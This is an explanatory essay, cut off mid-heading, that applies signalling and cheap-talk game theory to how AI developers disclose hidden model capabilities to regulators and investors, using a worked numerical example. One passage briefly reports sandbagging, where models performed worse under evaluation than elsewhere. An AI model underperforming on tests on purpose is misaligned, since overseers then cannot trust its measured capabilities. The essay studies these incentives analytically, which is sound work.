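# Signalling games between AI developers and regulators over hidden model capabilities

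## What the developer knows, what the regulator sees, and how such games are solved

A signalling game is a game theory model in which one party has information that another lacks, and the second must respond to what the first chooses to say or do. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces the idea to Michael Spence's account of education as a way for able workers to prove themselves to employers, and to Amotz Zahavi's account of how animals advertise their fitness. Economists have since applied it to warranties, insurance, share offerings and lawsuits.

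The same structure fits a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence. The developer has tested its system, and the government agency that regulates it mostly has not. A very capable system may also be dangerous, because attackers as well as defenders can use it to find flaws in a bank's software, and the agency would want strict rules for it. If the system is ordinary, strict rules waste money. The agency could ask the developer how capable the system is, but the developer knows that its answer will also reach investors and customers, who pay more for a powerful system.

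### What only the developer knows

The plainest case of private knowledge is a model that nobody outside the company has used. In early December 2026, unreleased models at two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, turned out to have separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that encrypts information online, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. An outsider with access only to the public products could hardly have inferred that the unreleased models could do this. More generally, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for policymakers.

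A public release generates user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, whether or not the company wants them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a system used only inside the company produces none of this evidence, so a regulator cannot independently establish which such systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must send the regulator trial protocols and results before and during testing.

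Outsiders may be unable to tell what a released model can do. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and they often keep a "helpful-only" version for research, which complies with any request. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, which was evidence about its safeguards but not about its underlying skill. The helpful-only version fell well below the capability that an autonomous operation would need. An outsider with ordinary access would see only the refusal. Developers sometimes also release versions of a model with different safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model both as Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards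 lifted.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists further facts that developers usually keep internal: what share of the company's computing goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and what share of the models' changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers disclose some of this information voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from an early version of Mythos.

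A regulator that runs its own tests learns more about a model but still knows less than the developer. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that a regulator who can query a model, but cannot inspect its weights or training, must infer compliance from the model's behaviour on a finite set of test cases. Trade-secret protection often rules out deeper access.

Developers' knowledge of their own models is also limited. They cannot always predict what a new model will do, many benchmarks fail to measure the skill they are named for, and models in experiments have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely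 changed. In 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models partly because they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a dangerous threshold. Companies may also find it convenient not to run some tests, since they then have no bad results to report.

A developer's *type* here therefore means the private evidence it has about its system, which may not reflect the system's true capabilities. A high-type developer has evidence that its system is very capable and therefore hazardous, while a low-type developer has evidence that its system is not. The numerical example below assumes that this evidence is correct.

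### Who is listening

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, observes that anything visible a company does can work as a signal, and that the company cannot choose which of its actions others treat as signals. Rosenstock also notes that one signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators, who are the four most important audiences here.

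The regulator decides how tightly to restrict the system. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes a strict case. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after launching them, to comply with a presidential directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. About two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and OpenAI agreed to offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's technology council, traced the scrutiny to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in April had told Washington, in Sacks's paraphrase, that "he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks is not a neutral witness, and a model that good at finding software flaws might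 have drawn attention without any warning, but officials did hear one before they imposed the restrictions.

Investors and customers decide what the developer is worth, and they hear much of what the regulator hears. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of conflicting warnings about the encryption findings unsettled markets, before the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm them.

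Charnock and colleagues explain that details about a developer's models can reveal a new training run to rivals well before release. They add that rivals could feel pressure to speed up their own research if they learn that the developer has moved much of its computing to internal research.

The public is the least able to check anything, but it has some influence. Kwon and Casper note that companies often make real improvements when problems with released systems become visible.

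### A running example

In the standard game, chance sets the type of the *sender*, here the developer, and only the sender learns it. The *receiver* starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to each type before the sender says or does anything. The sender then chooses a *message*, which may be a statement or an action. The receiver sees it, revises its probabilities and acts. Here the regulator and the market are both receivers, and they share one belief, μ, the probability that the developer is the high type.

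The numbers that follow are illustrative, and one unit stands for $100 million. The prior probability of the high type is 0.2. If the regulator puts light rules on a high type, the expected harm costs it 10. If it puts strict rules on a low type, delay and wasted effort cost it 4. When the rules fit the type it loses nothing. At belief μ, light rules therefore carry an expected loss of 10μ and strict rules one of 4(1 − μ), so the regulator turns strict once

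10μ ≥ 4(1 − μ), which means μ ≥ 4/14 ≈ 0.286.

The prior of 0.2 lies below this threshold, so rules are light by default.

The developer earns B·μ from the market, where B = 6 is the market gain it would earn if investors and customers were certain its system is the high type. Under strict rules it also loses the rule burden, R = 3. These payoffs give two benchmarks, one in which observers learn nothing about the type and one in which they know it.

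| | Observers learn nothing (μ = 0.2, light rules) | Observers know the type |
|---|---|---|
| High-type developer | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Low-type developer | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 |
| Developer, average over types | 1.2 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Regulator's expected loss | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 0 |

Knowing the type is worth 2.0, or $200 million, to the regulator, so that is the most it should pay for a perfect test. A high-type developer also gains when its type is revealed (3 instead of 1.2), while a low-type developer loses its entire payoff. On average, developers are 0.6 worse off when the type is known. The market pays 1.2 on average in both columns, so the difference is the rule burden, which falls on the one developer in five with a high-type system.

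The developer's payoff rises with μ to about 1.7 just below the threshold, drops to about −1.3 when strict rules take effect, and passes 1.2 again only once μ exceeds 0.7. The developer does worst when others are only partly convinced that its system is powerful, because it then bears the full burden of the strict rules but gets only part of the reward.

The light default depends heavily on setting the cost of a missed hazard at 10. With the prior at 0.2, the regulator would be strict from the start if that cost were 16 or more ($1.6 billion). That is a low threshold for a catastrophe, so the light default comes from the numbers chosen for this example and shouldn't be read as a finding about the world.

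The example leaves out three things. First, capability comes in degrees and varies by field, so a real developer can distort a claim slightly without stating the opposite of the truth. Second, safety is separate from capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and the example can't represent a system that is both powerful and well guarded. Third, the regulator in the example cares only about the two errors, weighted as given. An official who is blamed for every accident but never for a delayed product would become strict far below 0.286, while one who wants a national champion would do so only far above it.

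### Equilibrium, and what happens after a surprise

What should observers conclude from a message? That depends on who would send it. Bayes' rule makes this exact: the belief after a message is the probability that a high type exists and sends it, divided by the total probability that anybody sends it. Suppose that every high-type developer issues a public warning about its system, and that a quarter of low-type developers do so too. Then a warning raises the belief to

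μ = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

Silence lowers it to zero, since only low types stay silent.

Developers choose their messages by anticipating what observers will infer, and observers take this into account when interpreting the messages. In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, the developers' choices and the observers' inferences are consistent with each other. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, sets three conditions. Each type of sender sends the message that serves it best, given how the receiver will respond. After any message that some type sends, the receiver forms its belief by Bayes' rule and takes the best action for that belief. After a message that no type sends, the receiver's action must be the best one for *some* belief.

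In a *separating* equilibrium the two types send different messages, so μ moves to 0 or 1 and the regulator's loss falls to zero. In a *pooling* equilibrium both send the same message, so μ stays at 0.2 and the loss stays at 2.0. *Partly separating* equilibria lie between these, and the pattern of warnings above is one if warnings are free. A developer that warns gets 6 × 0.5 − 3 = 0 and a silent one also gets 0, so neither type gains by switching. The regulator is strict after a warning and wrong half the time, which reduces its expected loss to 0.4 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This equilibrium is fragile because the high type has no positive reason to keep warning, and both types would be better off if neither ever warned.

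The third condition strongly affects which outcomes are possible. Suppose all developers stay silent, and then one unexpectedly issues a warning. Bayes' rule now gives zero divided by zero, so it doesn't determine what observers should believe about that developer. If they conclude that it must be the high type, the warning earns 6 − 3 = 3, every developer wants to issue one, and the silence cannot last. If they conclude that it must be a low type pretending to be high, the warning earns 0, less than the 1.2 from silence, and nobody issues one. A belief of 0.5 also gives a payoff of 0 and deters the warning. The same payoffs are therefore consistent with several outcomes, depending on what observers would believe after a warning that nobody is expected to issue.

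Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, say that a receiver in this position "threatens with beliefs". Game theorists have tried to rule out the less reasonable threats. The best-known test is the intuitive criterion of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, under which observers should give no weight to a type that could not gain from the surprising message however they reacted to it. In the example, the test excludes neither type when sending the warning does not lower the sender's payoff, because either type would gain from being taken for the high type. The test starts to exclude types when sending the message lowers one type's payoff more than the other's. Wolitzky also records an objection to the whole approach, the Stiglitz critique. According to this critique, the criterion relies on an imagined speech in which the sender explains why its surprising message should be believed, and if senders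 can make such speeches, the model should include them.

### Three kinds of message

Nothing so far stops a low-type developer from copying a high-type one. It gets 0 when observers know its type and would get 3 if they took it for high. Whether it can copy depends on the message. Sobel treats the possibilities as one game with different costs: a message may be free for every type, cost some types more than others, or be so costly to send falsely that only the types it truly describes can send it.

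| Kind of message | What limits it | An example from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nothing: it is free, binds nobody and cannot be checked | "Our next model is far ahead of anything public" |
| Costly signal | Its cost differs by type, so that one type can afford it and the other cannot profitably copy it | Giving up sales by holding a model back |
| Verifiable evidence | The developer can withhold it but cannot fake it | A test result that outsiders can reproduce |

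A single announcement often mixes all three. Taken alone, Amodei's description of Mythos to officials was cheap talk. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic also published detailed benchmark results before releasing the model, which count as evidence only to the extent that outsiders can check them. Anthropic gave up revenue by holding the model back in the meantime, but observers can learn something from that only if a developer with a weaker model would have found it harder to do.

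## Unsupported claims: what cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk does not itself stop a developer from lying, but listeners can sometimes learn from it, depending on what the developer wants from them.

### Claims that every developer wants believed

When investors are the only audience, the developer in the running example earns 6μ from them, so both types want investors' belief μ to be as high as possible. If hearing the word "powerful" raised that belief above 0.2, a low-type developer would say it too, since doing so doesn't lower its payoff. Bayes' rule would then put the belief back at 0.2, and investors would learn nothing from the word. Different wording doesn't help, because both types will send whichever message produces the highest belief. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves the same result in a model of conflict and reassurance, where every type of sender wants the other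 side to cooperate more and cheap talk doesn't change the other side's behaviour.

Game theorists call an uninformative outcome of this kind a *babbling* equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one, even when both sides would gain from honest communication. If the regulator ignores the developer's claims, the developer has no reason to make them reflect its test results, and if the claims don't reflect the results, the regulator is right to ignore them. The theory can therefore show that informative talk is possible, but not that it is guaranteed.

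### When interests partly agree

The argument about investors assumed that both types want the same response. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's. In their standard example, the sender knows a number t, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver chooses an action a and loses (a − t)², so it wants the action to match t. The sender loses (a − t − b)², so it wants an action higher than t by a fixed amount b, its bias.

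The sender can't credibly report an exact value of t, because if the receiver believed such reports, a sender with t = 0.5 and b = 0.1 would report 0.6. Vaguer reports can be credible because a sender may prefer one broad category to another even when it would like to misreport t within a category. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which interval contains t, and the receiver responds with the midpoint of that interval.

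With two intervals, everything depends on the sender exactly at the cut, t₁, who must be indifferent between the two messages. The receiver responds with t₁/2 to the lower message and (1 + t₁)/2 to the upper one. The sender at the cut wants t₁ + b, so that point must lie halfway between the two responses:

t₁ + b = (2t₁ + 1)/4, which gives t₁ = 1/2 − 2b.

For b = 0.1 the cut falls at 0.3. The receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65, and the sender at the cut, who wants 0.4, is 0.25 away from both. When b reaches 1/4 the cut falls to zero, the lower interval disappears and talk conveys nothing. With more intervals, each must be longer than the one below it by 4b. The largest possible number is the smallest integer not below

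−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b).

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Where they lie | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1 | 0.083 |

For a developer facing a regulator, t can stand for how hazardous the system is and a for how strict the rules are. The bias is then negative, because the developer wants somewhat lighter rules than the regulator would choose, and the intervals are mirrored. With a bias of −0.1, the cut moves to 0.7. "Our system poses no severe risk" then means only that the hazard is between 0 and 0.7, while an admission of severe risk places it between 0.7 and 1, so admissions are more precise than reassurances. A developer that wants rules lighter by a quarter of the scale can't tell the regulator anything.

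This reading assumes that a developer with a more hazardous system wants stricter rules than one with a safer system, though not as strict as the regulator would like. That is plausible for a company that would itself bear much of the losses from an accident. It is false in the running example, where strict rules lower both types' payoffs by 3 and neither type wants them. The regulator must also know the size and direction of the bias to interpret the messages, and a company's real attitude to regulation is hard to observe.

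### One statement, two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, give the example of a firm that always wants a high bond rating and always wants its union to ask for low wages. Neither the bond-raters nor the union could believe what the firm told them privately. But a public claim to be prosperous pleases the bond-raters and also encourages the union to ask for higher wages. The firm's reasons to overstate and understate its prosperity may therefore cancel out, making its public claim credible. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. A developer can face the same conflict, with investors in place of the bond-raters and a regulator in place of the union.

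Their test for full honesty in public adds up each type's gains and losses with both audiences from telling the truth. In the running example, a high type that tells the truth gains 6 from investors and loses 3 to strict rules, so it is 3 better off telling the truth. A low type that tells the truth gives up 6 from investors and saves 3 in rule burden, so it is 3 better off lying. In general, the high type is honest only if the market gain B is at least as large as the rule burden R (B ≥ R), and the low type only if R ≥ B. Talk can therefore fully separate the types only if B = R, which would happen only by luck.

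Full honesty becomes easier if the two types' payoffs differ. Suppose customers found out within weeks that a low-type system was ordinary, so that a false claim was worth only 2 to its developer. The low type would then lose 1 by lying and the high type would still gain 3 by telling the truth, so their claims alone would be enough to tell them apart.

Without such a difference, a public statement can still convey part of the truth. Suppose high types say "powerful" with probability 0.6 and low types with probability 0.1, and both otherwise say "ordinary".

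| | After "powerful" | After "ordinary" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a high type sending it | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| Probability of a low type sending it | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Belief μ | 0.12/0.20 = 0.6 | 0.08/0.80 = 0.1 |
| Rules (strict above 0.286) | Strict | Light |
| Developer's payoff | 6 × 0.6 − 3 = 0.6 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Regulator's expected loss | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 |

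Both messages give the developer a payoff of 0.6 whatever its type, so neither type can gain by changing its behaviour, and the regulator's beliefs are correct given that behaviour. The regulator hears "powerful" a fifth of the time, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.12, down from 2.0. The 0.6 probability that a high-type developer speaks up can equally be the share of such developers that choose to, for reasons outsiders can't see, so no company has to randomise.

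However, the developer now earns 0.6, half of the 1.2 it earned when observers learned nothing. Investors still pay 1.2 on average, because beliefs still average 0.2. The developer loses the other 0.6 to the strict rules, which cost it 3 when they apply and now apply a fifth of the time.

### Why talk works here, and who benefits

Both types of developer in the running example want their audience to believe the same thing, yet the developer's statement still conveys information. Because the regulator hears the statement as well as investors, the developer's payoff drops at the threshold, so two quite different beliefs can give the developer the same payoff.

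*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders whose preferences don't depend on what they know. Every message such a sender uses must give it the same payoff, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones. The sender becomes credible by making its most attractive message less informative. In the paper's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms and always prefers the second. If it recommended the second only when that was the better reform, the recommendation would be so persuasive that the think tank would make it every time. In equilibrium, it also recommends the second reform in a third of the cases where the first is better. A lawmaker who hears that recommendation is then only 75% confident that the second reform is better and adopts it half the time, so the think tank gains nothing by lying. The message "powerful" works the same way in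 the running example. Some low types send it too, so it raises the belief only to 0.6, where strict rules exactly cancel the extra market reward.

Unlike the think tank, the developer can't gain from talking. The beliefs after different messages must average 0.2, so at least one message leaves the belief at 0.2 or lower, where rules are light and the developer's payoff is at most 1.2. Since all its messages give it the same payoff, none can give it more than 1.2, which is what it gets from babbling.

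There is a family of partly informative equilibria, in which the two beliefs differ by R/B = 0.5. If x is the belief after "ordinary", the developer earns 6x and the regulator's expected loss is 0.8 + 0.4x + 28x². At x = 0.1, this gives the earnings of 0.6 and expected loss of 1.12 above. The regulator does best at x = 0, where the developer earns nothing. In the running example, the developer earns less the more the regulator learns from talk. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, both sides prefer the most informative equilibrium before the sender learns its type.

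### Separate meetings

Suppose the developer speaks to investors and the regulator separately, and neither hears what the other was told. Investors face the problem described at the start of this section and learn nothing. With the regulator, the developer cares only about avoiding strict rules, so it won't send any message that leads to them. The regulator therefore keeps light rules whatever it hears, and its expected loss stays at 2.0. The developer keeps its 1.2, so it would choose private meetings if it could. Farrell and Gibbons expect this in similar cases, where a sender may refuse to speak in public but still be willing to make "necessarily meaningless" statements in private.

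Privacy of this sort is hard to maintain. What Amodei told Washington about Mythos soon reached the press, where investors could read it too.

Public statements can also be less informative than private ones. Farrell and Gibbons describe a case they call subversion, in which the sender would be honest with one audience in private, but a second audience gives it a strong reason to lie. A developer that wants rules to follow the hazard, with only a small bias in Crawford and Sobel's sense, could brief its regulator usefully in private. If investors were also listening, a low type might exaggerate to impress them. Whether a regulator should prefer public or private claims depends on whether the developer would agree to strict rules for a system it knew to be hazardous.

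### Two objections to the informative equilibrium

The equilibrium with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.1 satisfies every formal condition, but there are good reasons to doubt that developers and observers would settle on it.

The developer could try to talk observers out of this equilibrium. Joseph Farrell proposed a test for cheap talk based on a speech like the one behind the intuitive criterion. An equilibrium fails if some group of types would gain from making the speech and no type outside the group would. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) points out that when all types have the same preferences, the only such group is all of them, and the speech helps them only if they currently earn less than they would from babbling. The developer is in this position, since it earns 0.6 in the equilibrium and would earn 1.2 from babbling.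 It could announce, "Companies say these things whatever their tests show, so please disregard our choice of words." Both types would gain if observers agreed, so the equilibrium fails Farrell's test. A regulator might reasonably refuse to listen, since it loses 0.88 by agreeing.

The other objection is that both types must be indifferent between the two messages. Steg and colleagues ask which equilibria survive when types differ slightly in their preferences. They find that in games with two types and two resulting beliefs, an equilibrium survives only if one of the beliefs is certain or the receiver has enough equally good responses to mix between. They allow survival to depend on the direction of the difference. If an equilibrium had to survive every small difference, only the babbling payoff would remain.

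The running example behaves the same way. Suppose strict rules cost a high type 2.9 and a low type 3. The beliefs of 0.6 and 0.1 can't hold in equilibrium, because no pair of beliefs makes both types indifferent. Developers instead follow the pattern of warnings from the first section, in which every high type and a quarter of low types say "powerful". The high type now gains from speaking, earning 0.1 instead of 0, and the regulator's expected loss falls to 0.8. If strict rules cost the high type 3.1 instead, no informative equilibrium survives. High types would be slightly keener than low types to avoid strict rules, so any message that triggered those rules would appeal more to low types than to high types.

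It is hard to say whether strict rules would cost a company more or less when its system is more powerful. Delaying a more valuable product costs more, which would make talk useless. But a company with a powerful system may already have built the safeguards that strict rules demand, so the rules would cost it less. Whether the company's claims convey anything therefore depends on a difference of a few per cent in the burden of the rules, which a regulator could hardly measure.

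### Comparisons between hazards

A developer can say which of its system's abilities are more concerning without saying how concerning any of them is. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that such comparisons can be credible even when the sender's preferences don't depend on the truth. A sender who always wants a higher estimate, or always a lower one, can't communicate about a single quantity. With two or more quantities, there is always some comparison for which the sender is indifferent between the possible answers.

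Suppose a system's hazards in cybersecurity and in biology are independent and each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The developer wants the regulator's estimates of both to be low and cares equally about each. Both estimates start at 0.5. If the developer says that cybersecurity is the greater hazard, that estimate rises to 2/3 and the biology estimate falls to 1/3. Naming biology would swap the two estimates. The total is 1 either way, so the developer gains nothing by lying, and the regulator learns where to send its inspectors. If the developer cares more about one estimate than the other, it can still make an informative comparison, but the comparison no longer means simply that the named hazard is larger.

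Whether the developer benefits depends on how the regulator uses the estimates. If the regulator sets its rules by the worse hazard, the comparison raises the estimate it uses from 0.5 to 0.67, so the developer would rather say nothing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove more generally that talk hurts senders who prefer middling estimates all round to extreme ones, and helps senders with the opposite preference. Even a helpful comparison leaves the overall level of hazard unknown, and the regulator needs to know that level to choose between light and strict rules.

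### What people do in experiments

In laboratory games, people tell more of the truth than these models predict. Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. As predicted, senders revealed less when their interests differed more from the receivers', and average payoffs were close to those of the most informative equilibrium. But senders' messages were more informative than any equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they should have.

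Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the two-audience theory on 48 Princeton students. In their version of mutual discipline, senders told the truth 43% of the time when speaking to one receiver alone and 63% when speaking to the other alone. Babbling would give 50%. When both receivers heard the same message, senders told the truth 94% of the time. Public statements disciplined senders in this game, but its payoffs allowed full honesty, unlike those in the running example.

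Receivers did less well. In one game the sender had a strong reason to be honest with the first receiver and a weaker reason to deceive the second. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, but the second receiver believed them only 17% of the time, apparently because it considered its own conflict with the sender and overlooked the sender's reason to be honest with the first receiver. These errors shrank as the students gained experience. A regulator could make the same mistake if it dismissed a developer's alarming public statement as self-serving without asking how the statement might harm the developer with other audiences.

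Whether to expect the same surplus of truth from companies depends on what causes it. If people tell the truth because they dislike lying, a company's staff might bring some of that dislike to its statements. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) tried to separate this explanation from another, that senders misjudge how receivers will react. Subjects played in two-person teams, and the experiment recorded the advice that teammates gave each other. Most senders chose the best message given what they believed about receivers, but those beliefs were often wrong. Honesty in a separate task with no receiver to influence poorly predicted honesty in the game, and concern for the other side's payoff made almost no difference.

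Their results also show that a vague message can reveal what the sender is hiding. The sender saw one of two colours, blue or green, and had reason to hide green. In equilibrium the messages should convey no information. Senders who saw blue nearly always said so, while those who saw green mostly said either "blue" or "the colour is either blue or green". The vague message was true whichever colour the sender had seen, but 92% of the time it came from a sender who had seen green. About half the receivers still took it at face value.

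If mistaken beliefs about listeners explain most of the truth-telling beyond what theory predicts, companies should show less of it than students do. A developer employs people to predict how investors and officials will react, it makes such statements repeatedly, and the sums at stake are far larger than the roughly $30 that Battaglini and Makarov's subjects took home. Competition may reduce honesty further. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders addressed one receiver, and exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down.

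Excessive trust may last longer than excessive honesty, because many people who hear a company's claims, such as small investors or members of the public, get little practice at judging them. Risk aversion or general distrust can also make receivers give messages too little weight, as Lore and Heydari (2026) note in their review of earlier experiments in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*. Laboratory experiments also leave out things that companies face, including penalties for false statements and employees who know the truth. Where these leave a developer worse off for lying, its statement is no longer cheap talk.

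## When exaggerating capability pays, and when playing it down does

A developer known to be the high type gets the market gain B minus the rule burden R, and one known to be the low type gets nothing. Passing for high rather than low is therefore worth B − R. Low-type developers have a reason to exaggerate when B is greater than R, and high-type developers have a reason to play their systems down when B is less than R.

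The running example has so far set B at 6 and R at 3. Lowering B to 2 reverses the direction of the lie.

| Developer's payoff | B = 6, R = 3 | B = 2, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Observers are certain it is high | 3 | −1 |
| Observers are certain it is low | 0 | 0 |
| Observers learn nothing (μ = 0.2, light rules) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Who gains by passing for the other type | Low type, by 3 | High type, by 1 |

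With B = 2, a developer's payoff is highest, at about 0.57, when μ is just below the regulator's threshold of 0.286. The developer therefore still wants observers to think its system is almost powerful enough to need strict rules, rather than useless.

The rule compares being known as a high type with being known as a low type, but few claims move observers from one certainty to the other. A claim that raises observers' belief that the developer is a high type from μ₀ to μ₁ and triggers strict rules benefits the developer only if B(μ₁ − μ₀) > R. From the prior of 0.2, the belief can rise by at most 0.8, so with R = 3, exaggeration is worthwhile only if B exceeds 3.75, even if everyone believes the claim. When B is between 3 and 3.75, a low type would rather pass for high than be known as low, but would most prefer that observers learn nothing.

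### What moves B and R

Fundraising increases B sharply for a short time. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what American companies outside the technology industry said about AI with the AI staff they employed. A later poster by Li on the same study reports that companies talked much more about AI on earnings calls held within a week of a share offering, and that the stock market rewarded this talk about seven times as much as at other times. If B were normally 1 and rose to 7 in the week before an offering, a developer would have a reason to play its system down for most of the year and exaggerate that week, even if the system and the rules stayed the same.

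Recruitment and sales also affect B. Researchers may prefer to work on the most capable systems, which gives a developer a reason to exaggerate even when it isn't raising money. A developer can sell skill at finding software flaws, but there is hardly a legal market for skill at designing pathogens, so the same company may overstate its system's ability in cybersecurity and understate it in biology.

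Rules that begin at a capability threshold, by contrast, impose all of R at one point. A developer whose test results fall just above the threshold can escape the whole burden with a small understatement, while one far above it would need a larger and riskier lie. A cluster of reported results just below a threshold would be a warning sign of understatement. Licensing adds to R through fees and delay. Export limits add to it by removing foreign customers, who are part of the reason a developer wants a reputation for powerful models. If half of B came from abroad, a ban on foreign sales would raise R from 3 to 6, and B − R would fall to zero. The American restrictions of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models, were of this kind.

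How people check claims can also affect whether exaggerating or understating them works better. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI system's answers to look as reliable on a user's subject as on the subjects it advertises. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by making answers bolder than the evidence warrants. More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believed. Statements about capability may work similarly. If journalists and officials mostly investigate startling claims, a developer whose system is far ahead of expectations has a reason to understate what it can do.

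### Is exaggeration a dominant strategy?

Exaggeration is not strictly dominant, even when B exceeds R. A strategy is *strictly dominant* if it gives a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the other players do. In the running example, saying "powerful" and saying "ordinary" both earn 1.2 if every listener ignores the claim. If investors ignore the claim but the regulator believes it, exaggerating earns 1.2 − 3 = −1.8.

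Credulous listeners change this. Suppose a share λ of investors takes claims literally, giving a belief of 1 after "powerful" and 0 after "ordinary". These investors add λB to the developer's payoff from "powerful" whatever anyone else thinks. The worst the regulator can do in response is to turn strict, which costs R. Exaggeration is therefore strictly dominant if

λB > R,

provided the other listeners never think less of a firm for making the higher claim. In the example this means 6λ > 3, so more than half of investors must be credulous. The proviso matters most where R is small. If R were 0.6, a λ just above 0.1 would satisfy the inequality, but the other nine tenths of investors could easily wipe out the gain by treating "powerful" as a mark of a weak company.

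Every developer can end up exaggerating even when exaggeration is not a dominant strategy. If they all say "powerful", a sophisticated regulator learns nothing from the word, rules stay light, and R drops out of the comparison. With λ = 0.1, a developer that says "powerful" then earns 6 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1.68. A developer that says "ordinary" earns 1.08 if the sophisticated investors keep their belief at 0.2. With λ = 0.6, saying "powerful" earns 4.08. Credulous investors pay 3.6 of that, for systems that justify only 0.72 on average. The regulator's expected loss remains 2.0.

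Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study the same situation when capability comes in degrees. The sender knows the true state x and wants listeners' average response to be x + b. Sophisticated listeners work out x from the message, so the credulous share must supply the whole bias, and the sender reports

x + b/λ.

If a sender wants the average response to exceed the true value x by b = 0.1, and a fraction λ = 0.25 of listeners are credulous, the sender overstates x by 0.4. Credulous listeners respond with x + 0.4 and sophisticated ones with x, so the average response is x + 0.1, as the sender wanted. If only a tenth of listeners are credulous, the sender overstates x by 1.0. Greater exaggeration can therefore be a sign that most listeners recognize it and correct for it.

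This result holds only if claims have no upper limit. Kartik and colleagues note that when the state has a maximum, messages reveal the truth only up to some point below it. In the running example the maximum is "powerful", so low types can claim it too, and sophisticated listeners can no longer correct for the exaggeration. Credulous listeners also weaken a company's incentive to remove its own conflicts of interest. When all listeners are sophisticated, a conflict only makes the sender's messages less informative, so the sender would gain by removing it. But a sender that can profit from deceiving some listeners may keep the conflict. Kartik and colleagues see this as a reason for regulators to require financial firms to separate research from investment banking. A developer could similarly separate the staff who test models from those who raise money.

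Share prices suggest that λ is above zero. In Li's data, an increase of one standard deviation in AI talk was associated with returns about 0.25% higher over the three days around an earnings call, while AI hiring had no immediate effect. On Li's poster, the gains from talk fade and reach −1.9% within a year. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper, similarly finds that investors overvalue companies for about three quarters after inflated AI claims. Credulous investors would produce a temporary rise like this, but its size isn't enough to determine λ, because it also depends on how much a routine remark about AI would be worth if it were true. In the colour experiment in the previous section, about half the receivers took an evasive message at face value. A λ near one half is therefore conceivable among inexperienced listeners, but it seems high for the investors who set a large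 developer's share price.

### When strict rules hurt rivals more

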